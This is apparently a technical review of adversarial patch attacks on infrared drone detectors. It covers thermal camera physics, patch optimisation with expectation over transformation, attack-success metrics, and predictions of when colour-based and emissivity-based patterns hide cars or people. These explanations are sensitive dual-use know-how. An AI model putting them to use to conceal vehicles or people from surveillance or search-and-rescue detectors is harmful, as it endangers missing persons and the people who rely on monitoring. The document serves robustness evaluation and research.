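# Adversarial attacks on infrared and aerial imagery in drone perception

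## How thermal drone perception works and what an adversarial attack is

Thermal drone perception is the automatic detection of people, vehicles and other objects in infrared video from an unmanned aircraft. The camera detects heat given off by the scene, so it needs no daylight, and a neural network (a program that has learned its task from labelled examples) marks the objects in each frame. An adversarial attack is a change to the image, or to something in front of the camera, computed to make the network fail. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, date the discovery to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that noise too faint for people to notice could mislead an image classifier. That work used ordinary photographs, and several of its assumptions are rather poorly suited to thermal images taken from 100 metres up.

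Emergency agencies now fly drones in search patterns and run person detectors over the footage, according to *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors. One operator can then review ground that a team on foot would need days to walk, and time is the main factor in survival. Thermal cameras are useful for searching in the dark, where detectors that rely on colour images can fail. In the benchmark's tests on colour images, low light reduced recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds, to zero for all three detector designs. Drones can also help road authorities monitor traffic. *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) describes systems that turn detected vehicles into trajectories, from which a control centre estimates flow and spots congestion. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives surveillance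 and border patrol as uses for visible-infrared detectors, which combine a colour image and a thermal image of the same scene.

### From emitted heat to boxes on a screen

Objects at everyday temperatures emit long-wave infrared (LWIR) radiation, with wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. The amount rises with temperature and with emissivity, which is the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what an ideal emitter would give off at the same temperature. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, note that long-wave images mainly record emitted radiation, whereas mid-wave cameras (3 to 5 micrometres) also record a good deal of reflected sunlight by day.

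Most long-wave cameras use an uncooled microbolometer, a grid of tiny resistors. Each resistor warms slightly as it absorbs radiation, which changes its resistance, and a circuit reads the change. Because warming and cooling take time, a moving object leaves a one-sided trail in the image. The DJI Zenmuse XT2 is one such camera. Suo, Wang and colleagues (2022) used it to collect *HIT-UAV*, a public set of thermal drone images for detecting people and vehicles. According to DJI, the XT2's thermal sensor has 640 by 512 pixels, covers wavelengths from 7.5 to 13.5 micrometres and has a sensitivity better than 0.05 °C.

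Those resistors all respond slightly differently, and their responses drift as the camera warms up, so a raw image of a perfectly uniform wall would show stripes and blotches. To remove them, the camera periodically closes a shutter, records its even surface, and corrects each pixel until the image is uniform. This flat-field correction may freeze the picture while it runs, which takes under half a second on FLIR's *Tau 2*, listed by NERC, the British environmental research council, as the XT2's sensor core. Small differences between pixels remain. *Development and Performance of an Instrumentation Laboratory for Infrared Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a spread of at most 0.045 °C after correction when a medical thermal imager was pointed at black-painted paper. Measuring temperature accurately takes more work. *StarDICE IV* (2025) describes observing the sky with a Tau 2 and swinging an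 external plate in front of the lens between exposures, because the core has no thermal stabilisation.

The next step matters more for adversarial attacks than any other in the chain. A corrected pixel in the XT2's raw format has 14 bits, or 16,384 possible values, but ordinary video files hold 8 bits, or 256 grey levels. Software must decide which raw values become black and which become white. The simplest rule stretches the range of the current frame:

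grey level = 255 × (raw value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose that the temperatures in a frame span 20 °C, that a person is 10 °C warmer than the ground, and that raw values are proportional to temperature. The person then differs from the ground by about 128 grey levels. If a campfire enters the corner of the frame and widens the span to 100 °C, the difference shrinks to about 26 levels, although nothing about the person has changed.

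Engineers have several remedies, each with drawbacks. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024), a study of this conversion, lists clipping at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which would discard a small campfire, and various non-linear methods. Lenhard and colleagues found that the most common non-linear method in public datasets of thermal drone footage is histogram equalisation, which gives more grey levels to the values that many pixels share. Non-linear methods amplify noise and tend to weaken local detail in sparsely populated regions of the histogram, where a lone person in a wide cool field is likely to fall. DJI's *Zenmuse XT 2 User Manual* (2018) describes a contrast setting that favours either hot or cold parts of the scene and an option to leave the sky out of the calculation.

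Automatic gain control changes the conversion from frame to frame, and the conversion generally can't be undone without a record of the settings. HIT-UAV's frames are 8-bit, so an attack that shifts a pixel in one of them by 8 grey levels doesn't correspond to a fixed temperature change. In the example above, the shift would correspond to about 0.6 °C before the campfire appeared and about 3 °C afterwards.

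The 8-bit frame then goes to the detector. Ye and Kyrkou divide a modern detector into three parts. The backbone turns the image into maps of features at several scales, the neck merges those scales so that small and large objects both register, and the head produces the output. For each candidate object, the output is a rectangular box defined by four numbers, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Single-stage detectors, the best known being the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, compute all of this in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then refine them. Software then discards every box whose score is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering a car's score from 0.51 to 0.49 removes it from the operator's screen. Most attacks on detectors target this confidence score.

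### How many pixels an object covers

Ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one image pixel covers, follows from similar triangles. A pixel of pitch p, at focal length f behind the lens, spans an angle of about p / f. Extended straight down from height H, that angle covers

ground sampling distance = H × p / f

on the ground. DJI gives the XT2's pixel pitch as 17 micrometres, and Suo and colleagues used the version with a 25 mm lens. Dividing one by the other yields 0.68 milliradians, which agrees with the maker's own figure for the angle per pixel. At 100 m the result is 6.8 cm. The table works this out for the lowest and highest flights in HIT-UAV as well, for a person 0.5 m across the shoulders and a car of 4.5 by 1.8 m.

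| Height | Ground sampling distance | Person, 0.5 m across | Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | Ground in one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.1 cm | 12 pixels | 110 × 44 pixels | 26 × 21 m |
| 100 m | 6.8 cm | 7 pixels | 66 × 26 pixels | 44 × 35 m |
| 130 m | 8.8 cm | 6 pixels | 51 × 20 pixels | 57 × 45 m |

These are best cases. At the lens's f/1.1 aperture, diffraction alone spreads a point of 10-micrometre radiation over about 27 micrometres of the sensor, more than one and a half pixels. The microbolometer's slow response adds blur whenever the drone moves.

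Tilting the camera changes how many pixels a person fills. At an angle θ below the horizon, the line of sight lengthens to H / sin θ, so each pixel covers a larger area, but some of an upright person's height becomes visible. From 100 m, someone 1.7 m tall fills about 7 by 4 pixels seen from directly overhead, 6 by 12 at 50 degrees and 4 by 11 at 30 degrees (ignoring the depth of the body in the tilted views). This pattern is consistent with Suo and colleagues' observations that people look like points from directly overhead and that a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, recognised them best at intermediate angles.

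The camera's resolution also limits an attacker. A square panel 1.2 m wide, the size that Long and colleagues placed on car roofs, would cover about 18 by 18 pixels at 100 m and 14 by 14 at 130 m. Detail smaller than a pixel averages out before it reaches the detector. A person covers so few pixels that almost no pattern would fit.

### What goes wrong when a detector fails

Detectors make errors even when no one is attacking them. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) recounts a test by Manzini and Murphy, who ran a person detector on 18,759 colour frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector missed members of the search team, labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and gave no useful lead. An adversarial attack would aim to cause such errors.

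A missed person is the most serious detection error in a search, because the operator may cross off an area where somebody is lying. *AegisBench* found that detectors in bad conditions degrade mainly by missing people, while the boxes they still produce stay mostly in the right place. In traffic monitoring or surveillance, the equivalent error is a vehicle missing from the count. False alarms waste a ground team's time or lead an operator to ignore the boxes.

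In video, a system can also lose track of an object. A tracker links the detection boxes in successive frames and gives each object a lasting identity, and most trackers can bridge a few frames without a detection by extrapolation. After a longer gap, as Lenhard and colleagues point out, a new detection has to start the track again. The XT2 has a simpler tracking function, in which the operator draws a box around a subject and the camera follows it. According to the manual, if the camera loses the subject, the operator has to select it again by hand.

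### Perturbations, patches and the attacker's knowledge

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies these attacks as evasion, meaning that the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. NIST treats infrared as a type of image data in its taxonomy rather than as a separate category.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually bounded per pixel, that makes a model err. In the notation of Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, the attacker looks for a small δ such that

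f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, f the model and ε the largest change allowed. If ‖δ‖ stands for the greatest change at any pixel, an ε of 8 means that no pixel moves by more than 8 grey levels. Because the perturbation covers the whole frame, it would have to alter the road, the grass and everything else in view, and nobody can do that in a real scene.

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image or object whose pattern or shape an attacker optimises to make a detector miss or mislabel the object. The patch is limited in area, but the change to each pixel inside it is limited only by what the medium can produce. In visible light, the patch is typically printed. In thermal infrared, the medium must produce differences in emitted or reflected heat, and a printed pattern does this only where its inks or colours reach different temperatures or have different emissivities.

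Researchers test both forms as digital attacks, which alter stored image files, or as physical attacks, which they make in the scene and record with a real camera. Pasting a patch into a photograph with software is a digital attack, even if the patch is meant for a car roof. Chen and Chu write the image as R(scene), where R is everything the camera does, so a physical attacker can change only something in the scene. For a thermal drone camera, R includes the blur, the flat-field correction and the frame-dependent conversion to 8 bits. A digital attack on an 8-bit file bypasses all three.

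Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the confidence score would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the patch to lower the score. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can sometimes query the model and learn from its outputs, or can build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. An attack transfers when it works on a model, dataset or scene other than the one it was built on. NIST treats white-box tests as a measure of the worst case and black-box attacks as the practical ones. Few people outside the operating agency would know the weights of a drone's detector, so a high white-box success rate is better evidence of the model's weakness than of the danger in the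 field.

Most patch attacks that try to hide an object share one objective. Let p be the patch, x a scene, t a transformation, A(x, p, t) the scene with the transformed patch in place, and D the detector's confidence in the object. The attacker seeks

the p that minimises E[ D( A(x, p, t) ) ]

where E is the average over many scenes and many transformations. In a digital version A is simple: a mask M equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and

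A(x, p, t) = (1 − M) · x + M · t(p)

Long and colleagues use this form with two additions. They penalise abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a printer or camera would not reproduce. Because their patch has to work in two images at once, they also pass its colours through a small learned function that predicts how bright each colour will look in infrared.

Averaging over scenes keeps the patch from fitting only one photograph of one car. Averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step the optimiser randomly rotates, rescales, brightens or blurs the patch so that the final pattern works across the range of transformations used, though there is no guarantee that it works outside that range. Typical settings in the survey by Wang and colleagues are rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and contrast factors between 0.5 and 1.5. These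 settings suit a poster that a camera views at eye level, but a drone may approach a car from any heading, and in the campfire example above the image contrast fell to a fifth of its original value. An evaluator who reads that a patch "used EOT" therefore needs to know which transformations were included and how wide their ranges were.

### Counting detections and counting successes

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for a detector. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that have a correct box. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as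 the threshold changes, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

One of the detectors Suo and colleagues trained, YOLOv4, produced 4,333 correct boxes and 678 wrong ones and missed 447 objects, which gives a precision of 86% and a recall of 91%. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 84.75%. mAP weights the four classes equally, although "other vehicles" supplied only 26 of the correct boxes. An attack that wiped out this class alone would take 17.5 points off the mAP while hiding fewer than 1% of the objects the detector had found. Extra false alarms can also lower mAP. A fall in mAP is therefore a poor measure of how many people or cars an attack conceals.

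Attack success rate (ASR) is closer to that question: it is the share of cases in which the attack causes the intended failure. Long and colleagues define it as

ASR = (detections without patch − detections with patch) / detections without patch

If a detector finds 1,000 cars in clean images and 296 with the patch in place, the attack success rate (ASR) is 704 / 1,000, or 70.4%, which is the rate they report against YOLOv3 on drone images. The calculation excludes cars the detector missed in the clean images. It also compares totals rather than tracking individual cars, so a false detection caused by the patch can offset a car that the detector no longer finds.

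The rate also depends on the confidence threshold. Against YOLOv5, on the team's own dataset, the same kind of patch scored 64.0% at a threshold of 0.3 and 75.6% at 0.7. Papers also differ in whether they count objects, images or video frames. The difference is large for a drone that keeps a car in view. If each frame were an independent trial with a 70.4% chance of a miss, the car would escape detection in seven successive frames, one second of HIT-UAV's video, less than 9% of the time. Successive frames show the same car with the same patch, so they are far from independent and the true figure will be higher, but a per-image rate is not enough to calculate how much higher.

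Even if the 70.4% is counted correctly, it does not by itself show that the optimised pattern made the detector miss the cars. Any panel on a car roof covers part of the car, and the detector would miss some cars even if the panel were plain cardboard. The necessary control is a randomly patterned patch of the same size in the same position. Long and colleagues report 11.2% for random patches against YOLOv3, so about 112 of the 704 cars lost in the example would have disappeared anyway, leaving about 592 that the optimisation could account for. The gap is convincing, though the control was loose because their random patches varied in shape and size as well as colour. They also tried plain single-colour patches, which hid between 4.6% and 10.9% of vehicles in infrared. In a thermal image, the control should match the patch's average temperature as well as its area, because a uniformly cold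 or warm panel changes the contrast between car and road even without a pattern.

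## What radiation physics predicts about attacks seen from above

Researchers who attack aerial detectors have proposed two ways to make a thermal pattern without a power supply: colours that sunlight warms unequally, and materials with unequal emissivity. Fairly simple radiation formulas show when each pattern should be strong and when it should fade.

### Why thermal images have so little texture

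An opaque surface emits radiation because of its own temperature and reflects some from its surroundings. On the way to the camera, the air absorbs a little of both and adds some of its own. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection*, a study of thermal inspection of concrete, writes the total as a sum of these parts:

W = τ · [ e S T⁴ + (1 − e) S Tenv⁴ ] + (1 − τ) S Tair⁴

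Here e is the surface's emissivity, T its temperature, Tenv the effective temperature of whatever it reflects, Tair the temperature of the air and τ the share of radiation the air lets through. S is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, and all temperatures are in kelvin. The factor 1 − e means that a surface that emits poorly, such as bare metal, reflects heat well.

Most natural surfaces have an emissivity close to 1, so in a thermal image their own emission dominates the radiation they reflect. In *Why are thermal images blurry*, Bao, Jape and colleagues (2023) compare such a surface to a glowing light bulb, whose lettering is unreadable until the bulb is off. In visible light, a lawn shows its grain because the blades face the sun at different angles and reflect different amounts. In a thermal image, the lawn's emission swamps those reflections and does not depend on which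 way a blade faces. Bao and colleagues simulated snow, grass and sand at uniform temperature, giving the visible and thermal cameras the same resolution and sensor noise. The texture was vivid in the visible images and almost absent from the thermal ones, so a sharper thermal sensor would not restore it.

Contrast enhancement doesn't solve the problem either. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) reports that a common enhancement method raised the contrast of thermal images of faces but could not completely remove the effects of uneven temperature and emissivity. This is difficult because an ordinary thermal camera gives one number per pixel, and many combinations of temperature, emissivity and reflection produce the same number. For example, a warm panel that reflects a cold sky can look identical to a cold panel.

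### What hinders an attacker and what helps

A thermal detector receives one channel instead of the three a colour detector receives, and a car roof or a jacket often appears as an even patch of grey. The detector therefore has to rely mostly on the object's outline, its brightness relative to the ground and a few warm parts such as an engine or a face.

Even brightness is unreliable in a thermal image, because a person stands out only while the ground is warmer or colder than they are. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras*, flew over the same terrain twice in one morning at a height of 15 m. Five people were clearly visible at 08:00, but only three at 09:30, when the ground temperature had changed. This is a single pair of images, and people may have moved between them. *Aligned Radiometric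 RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026), on drone inspection of buildings, identifies recent weather and sensor stability as further influences.

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, compared grey values on clear days, on overcast days and at dusk. The values for cars and people shifted, but which of the two was brighter mostly stayed the same. If a detector has learned this brightness order, a disturbance has to exceed the gap between the classes to reverse it. They also note that other pairs of classes have no stable order.

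Most of this physics makes an attacker's task harder than in visible light. Thermal images have no hues to exploit, and heat spreads sideways. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvDyn* that this spreading blurs the edges of patterns made with heating elements, whereas a boundary between two emissivities stays sharp. In a thin sheet, a temperature difference fades over a distance of roughly √(kd/h), where k is the sheet's thermal conductivity, d its thickness and h the rate at which it loses heat per square metre per degree. For a car's steel roof 0.8 mm thick, losing 20 W/m² per degree, the distance is about 4.5 cm, or two-thirds of a pixel for the XT2 camera at 100 m. From that height, the camera blurs a pattern at least as much as the steel does.

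Other features favour the attacker. If a detector relies on outline and overall brightness, the patch may not need fine detail, because matching part of a car to the brightness of the road already changes the car's apparent shape. Objects also naturally lose contrast at certain hours, when a weaker patch might be enough. People nearby may not notice the patch, since two surfaces of the same visible colour can have very different emissivities.

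### Patterns that depend on sunlight

Long and colleagues rely on colour. For the surface temperature of a printed panel they give

T = ( aG / (eS) + Tamb⁴ )^(1/4)

where a is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G the strength of the sunlight and Tamb the ambient temperature. The formula follows from setting the absorbed sunlight, aG, equal to the net heat that the surface radiates, eS(T⁴ − Tamb⁴). Their example values are a = 0.9 for black and a = 0.2 for white.

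With sunlight of 800 W/m², an emissivity of 0.95 and an ambient temperature of 293 K (20 °C), the formula gives 379 K (106 °C) for black and 319 K (46 °C) for white, which is far too hot for a board lying in the open. It leaves out convection, the heat that moving air carries away. Adding a loss of 15 W/m² for each degree above air temperature, a plausible value for a light breeze, lowers black to about 327 K and white to about 301 K, and reduces the difference from 60 °C to 26 °C. Berkeley Lab's *Cool Roofs* reports a measured difference of 30 °C between a black roof and a white one on a summer afternoon. That is much closer to the corrected figure than to the original, though a roof is not a printed board and the conditions will have differed.

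If stronger wind doubles the heat the air removes, from 15 to 30 W/m² per degree, the temperature difference falls to between 15 and 16 °C.

Solar radiation is present by day in both sunny and cloudy weather, so Long and colleagues argue that the pattern should be consistently observable. But the temperature difference is roughly proportional to the strength of the light. Under heavy overcast, with 100 W/m² reaching the panel, the corrected calculation gives a difference of only about 3 °C. At night G is zero, so the term containing the colour drops out and the formula gives every part of the panel the ambient temperature. Some warmth would linger after sunset, but not for long, because the thin board stores little heat.

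The same problem affects the function they use to predict infrared brightness from printed colour. Its only input is colour, and they trained it on boards photographed in stable light, so it predicts the same brightness for a colour at noon and at dusk. Random brightness changes during optimisation lighten or darken the whole patch rather than reducing the contrast within it. Visible colour is also an imperfect guide to heating, because roughly half of the sun's energy is in the near infrared, which people cannot see. In their photographs, green absorbed more heat than red, which few people would guess by eye.

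### Patterns that depend on emissivity

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, propose to avoid this dependence on the sun by combining materials of different emissivity. They calculate infrared brightness from emission alone, as e S T⁴. Under this formula, a change in temperature multiplies the radiation from every part of the patch by the same factor, so a surface with emissivity 0.90 always emits six times as much as one with 0.15. They conclude that the pattern stays stable between day and night and from −20 °C to 50 °C. Their tests are simulations that use the same formula, so they cannot reveal an error in it.

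They leave out reflection because, they argue, an object in typical driving conditions is warmer than its surroundings, so its own emission dominates. They also argue that the relative contrast survives because reflection falls as emission rises. The claim that emission dominates is reasonable for a surface with an emissivity of 0.90. But a surface with an emissivity of 0.15 reflects 85% of the radiation that falls on it, so most of the radiation it sends to the camera can originate from other sources.

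Including reflection, and ignoring the air for the moment, the difference between two surfaces at the same temperature is

difference = (e₁ − e₂) · S · (T⁴ − Tenv⁴)

The contrast therefore depends on how much warmer the patch is than whatever it reflects. The table applies the formula to surfaces at 300 K (27 °C) with emissivities of 0.90 and 0.15. The apparent temperature is the temperature at which an ideal emitter would give off the same total radiation.

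| What the surfaces reflect | 0.90 surface appears at | 0.15 surface appears at | Difference in radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (emission only) | 292 K | 187 K | 344 W/m² |
| Sky at an effective 260 K | 297 K | 267 K | 150 W/m² |
| Sky at an effective 295 K | 300 K | 296 K | 22 W/m² |

If the low-emissivity surface reflected nothing and only emitted radiation, it would appear to be at −86 °C. The true contrast between the two surfaces is less than half of what the emission formula gives under a cold sky, and about a fifteenth under warm, low cloud. The weaker surface sends 66% as much radiation as the stronger one under the cold sky and 95% as much under the warm cloud. Knowing that the object is warmer than its surroundings is enough to predict which surface looks brighter, but not how much brighter. The pattern would vanish if the surroundings were also at 300 K, and it would reverse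 if they were warmer.

A measurement by Chen and colleagues supports including reflected as well as emitted radiation. They recorded an apparent temperature difference of only 2 to 3 °C between areas of a device whose emissivity they could change by 0.32. Emission alone would produce a difference of more than 20 °C near 300 K. With reflection included, a device 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings would show a difference of about 2 to 3 °C.

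These wattages cover all wavelengths, but the camera records only part of the long-wave band. A surface at 300 K emits about 38% of its radiation between 8 and 14 micrometres, so the differences at the camera are smaller in absolute terms. The sky needs a separate correction. *Bolometric Night Sky Temperature and Subcooling of Telescope Structures* (2020) explains that the effective sky temperature over all wavelengths is set mainly by those at which air is opaque, because that radiation comes from air near the ground and close to ground temperature. Thermal cameras work in a band where clear air is largely transparent, so a clear sky looks colder in that band than its all-wavelength temperature, and the gap between clear and overcast conditions is probably wider than in the table.

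The assumption of equal temperatures also may not hold. A high-emissivity surface loses more heat to a cold night sky, so it cools below its neighbour and loses some of its extra brightness. If the two parts are thermally separate, with air at 300 K and the same breeze as before, the 0.90 surface settles near 291 K and the 0.15 surface near 298 K. The difference in outgoing radiation under the 260 K sky then falls from 150 to about 105 W/m². In sunlight, unequal absorption could increase or reduce this difference.

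Emissivity can also vary with a surface's condition, whereas the argument requires it to be a fixed property of the material. *Infrared thermal imaging camera to measure low temperature thermal fields* (2024) lists wetness and dirt among the conditions that can make a surface's actual emissivity differ from its assumed value. The resulting temperature error can exceed the camera's own error. Water emits strongly in the long-wave band, so dew on the low-emissivity part of a patch would bring that part's emissivity closer to that of the rest.

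### What changes when the camera looks down

A drone camera sees roofs, bonnets and shoulders, which reflect the sky, while a street-level camera sees mainly upright surfaces, which reflect the ground, walls and other objects near air temperature. *Progress on Infrared Imaging Technology in Animal Production* recommends using sky temperature rather than air temperature as the reflected temperature outdoors, and notes that sky temperature changes with cloud and time of day. It adds that reflection has little effect on living tissue, which has a high emissivity. The sky should therefore matter far more for a metallic panel on a car than for the bare skin of a person beside it. An emissivity pattern may also be weaker when tested on someone's chest at street level than when lying flat under a clear sky.

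How cold a reflective panel appears also depends on the camera's angle. *Measurement of sky clarity using FIR radiometers* found that the apparent temperature of a clear sky rises from near the zenith towards the horizon, as the line of sight passes through more warm lower air. A smooth horizontal panel seen from directly overhead reflects the coldest part of the sky. When the camera is tilted 30 degrees below the horizon, the panel reflects sky only 30 degrees above the opposite horizon, or perhaps a building. A rough panel mixes reflections from many directions, so its apparent temperature should change less with the angle.

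An ordinary car may also look different from above. A painted roof has a high emissivity, so on a clear night it can cool below air temperature while the road still holds heat from the day. The car would then appear as a dark rectangle on a brighter road. A cold-looking patch would blend into the roof, and a pattern optimised on daytime images could have the wrong polarity.

Height affects the pattern mainly by increasing the area each pixel covers. Burke and colleagues describe how a pixel that straddles two surfaces records a mixture in proportion to the area of each. In one of their examples, an object at 20 °C fills 30% of a pixel, ground at 5 °C fills the rest, and the pixel reads 9.5 °C. They calculate that a round object completely fills more pixels than it partly fills only when its diameter exceeds about 10 pixels. With the XT2's 25 mm lens, an object 1.2 m wide falls to 10 pixels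 at about 175 m. Details inside a patch blend at much lower heights. From 100 m, a square 20 cm wide covers about 3 by 3 pixels, and unless it lines up with the pixel grid, it fills 4 pixels completely and shares 12 with the surfaces around it.

The air between target and drone matters much less. Burke and colleagues calculated that it lowers the apparent temperature of a 25 °C object by up to half a degree within the first 100 m when the air is colder than the object, and raises it when the air is warmer. The coldest air in their calculation was 0 °C, so half a degree would be about 2% of the difference between object and air. When the camera points straight down, the apparent temperatures of a patch and the car beneath it shift by almost the same amount, so the contrast between them should also fall by only about 2%. A tilted camera views objects at the top of the frame through more air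 than those at the bottom. Humidity and fog increase the air's effect.

A strongly reflecting patch could also reduce contrast in the rest of the image if the camera uses full-range stretching, as in the earlier campfire example. If the rest of the frame is between 290 and 310 K, a patch that appears at 267 K widens the range from 20 to 43 K, and the contrast of a person 10 K warmer than the ground falls from 128 grey levels to 59. Clipping the coldest 1% of pixels would largely prevent this, since a 1.2 m panel covers only about 0.1% of the frame from 100 m.

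### Predictions that flights can test

The next table gives the expected difference in apparent temperature between the two parts of a pattern on an upward-facing panel. The figures are rough estimates based on the assumptions above (sunlight of 800 or 100 W/m², a light breeze, and a sky at 260 or 295 K).

| Conditions | Colour pattern, absorptivity 0.9 and 0.2 | Emissivity pattern, 0.90 and 0.15 |
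|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 26 °C | Large, but unequal solar heating may add to it or cancel part of it |
| Overcast day | about 3 °C | 3 to 4 °C |
| Clear night | none | 22 to 30 °C |
| Overcast night | none | 3 to 4 °C |

The infrared part of a colour-pattern attack should weaken through the afternoon and fail after dark, even if the printed pattern still works on a colour camera under street lighting. A successful test at midday is therefore no evidence that the attack will work on thermal cameras at night, when search teams need them most.

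A good test of emissivity patterns would compare two nights with the same air temperature, one clear and one overcast. If the patch stays at the same temperature, the emission-only formula of Huang and colleagues gives the same contrast on both nights. When reflected sky radiation is included, the contrast in the table of sky temperatures falls on the overcast night to roughly a seventh of its clear-night value.

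A difference of a few degrees can still mislead a detector, because automatic gain control can magnify it. If an overcast scene spans only 6 °C, a pattern of 3 °C takes up half of the grey levels. The physics therefore predicts the contrast in the camera's raw values more reliably than it predicts the attack success rate, and a trial that stored only 8-bit video might not show the effect of the weather.

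As a drone climbs, the details of a patch should blend together before the whole patch disappears. An optimised patch should then perform increasingly like a plain panel with the same average radiation. If it still performs much better at heights where its details are smaller than a pixel, something other than those details must be responsible, such as a difference in average brightness between the patch and the plain panel.

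## What HIT-UAV and other aerial infrared datasets can test

Testing the predictions about sun and cloud requires new flights, but an evaluator can try an attack on stored images of thousands of real vehicles and people. The most useful images come with a record of how the drone was flying. Suo and colleagues compared twelve aerial datasets, seven of which contained thermal images. Only two of those seven, their own HIT-UAV and the vehicle dataset DroneVehicle, recorded both altitude and camera angle.

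### What HIT-UAV contains

"HIT" stands for "high-altitude infrared thermal". Suo and colleagues flew over schools, car parks, roads and playgrounds by day and night and recorded hundreds of videos, totalling 43,470 frames. Neighbouring frames were almost the same, so they kept one in fifteen, which left 2,898 images of 640 by 512 pixels. The videos run at seven frames a second, so successive images in the dataset are about 2.1 seconds apart, and the dataset represents less than two hours of flight.

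Three annotators drew boxes around 24,899 objects, on average between eight and nine per image, and checked one another's work. They used five categories: person, car, bicycle, other vehicle and "DontCare", which marks areas they could not identify, such as a blur that might be people. Each file name gives day or night, the altitude (60 to 130 m in steps of 10 m), the camera angle (30 to 90 degrees in steps of 10, where 90 is straight down), a weather code and a serial number.

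Every object has two boxes, a standard one with sides parallel to the image edges and an oriented one that turns to fit the object. Long and colleagues limited their digital patch to 30% of the vehicle's area, and a tester who uses the standard box to measure that area can easily exceed this limit. A car of 66 by 26 pixels, parked at 45 degrees to the image edges, has a standard box of 65 by 65 pixels, about two and a half times the car's own area. A patch that fills 30% of that box would have three-quarters of the car's area. The oriented box avoids this error and also gives the angle at which to draw the patch.

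### Accuracy on clean images

The table gives the average precision, in percent, of the detectors that Suo and colleagues trained. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out the rare "other vehicles" class.

| Detector | Persons | Cars | Bicycles | Other vehicles | mAP, four classes | Mean of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 89.88 | 92.64 | 86.48 | 69.99 | 84.75 | 89.7 |
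| SSD-512 | 85.6 | 96.3 | 86.0 | 74.4 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 75.5 | 95.6 | 86.4 | 46.8 | 76.8 | 85.8 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 16.86 | 83.61 | 51.9 | 49.17 | 50.38 | 50.8 |

YOLOv4-tiny scored 50.38% overall but missed almost all the people in the test images. It found 214, while YOLOv4 found 2,370.

All four detectors date from 2020 or earlier. *YOLO-UIR* (2025) describes a newer network for infrared drone images and reports an mAP of 90.7%. That study merged "other vehicles" into cars, so the closest comparison is with YOLOv4's 89.7% in the last column, a gain of about one point. Ignoring that difference in classes would make the gain look like six points. The network's size is more impressive, at 1.4 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest YOLOv8. A small detector therefore need not score poorly on people, though this one still missed some people and bicycles, many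 of which measure less than 10 pixels.

Suo and colleagues attribute the high scores to thermal imaging, which removes irrelevant detail. They point out that the best entry in a 2019 challenge on VisDrone, a set of visible-light drone images, reached only 55.82%. The two datasets differ in classes and scenes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the thermal camera.

### Why a high score is no evidence of robustness

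Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, not on the size of the gaps between their confidence scores. A detector that gives every car a confidence of 0.99 and every false box 0.01 has perfect average precision, and so does one that gives 0.51 and 0.49. At a threshold of 0.5, an attack on the second detector only has to lower a car's confidence by slightly more than 0.01 to make it miss the car. The first detector's wider margin may not protect it either, because a small, well-chosen change to an image can change a network's output a lot.

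Zhao and colleagues tested five kinds of digital attack on four detectors using M3FD, a set of street-level infrared images. The detectors scored between 71.3% and 86.9% on clean images, and each attack lowered all four below 20%. Three of the attacks changed no pixel by more than 8 grey levels. DINO, the most accurate detector, led SSD by 15.6 points on clean images but by only 1.4 points under the strongest attack. Blur and random noise lowered YOLOv8 from 81.6% to between 51.7% and 62.8%, whereas the attacks lowered it to between 7.6% and 12.7%.

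Choosing a detector by clean accuracy can favour the one that is more vulnerable to attack. When Zhao and colleagues used an established method to train YOLOv8 on attacked images, its clean score dropped to 65.8%, but it still scored at least 54% under the same attacks. These are white-box results on street-level images, so the figures may not hold for HIT-UAV. Clean accuracy should still be a poor guide to robustness there, because it is measured only on unattacked images.

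### Near-identical images in the training and test sets

HIT-UAV has 2,029 training images, 290 validation images and 579 test images. Suo and colleagues call this a 70/10/20 hold-out split, but they don't state whether they assigned images individually at random or kept all images from each video in the same set. They probably split individual images, because the counts are within one image of the intended shares. Splitting by whole video would rarely produce such a close match, although software could adjust the groups to achieve it.

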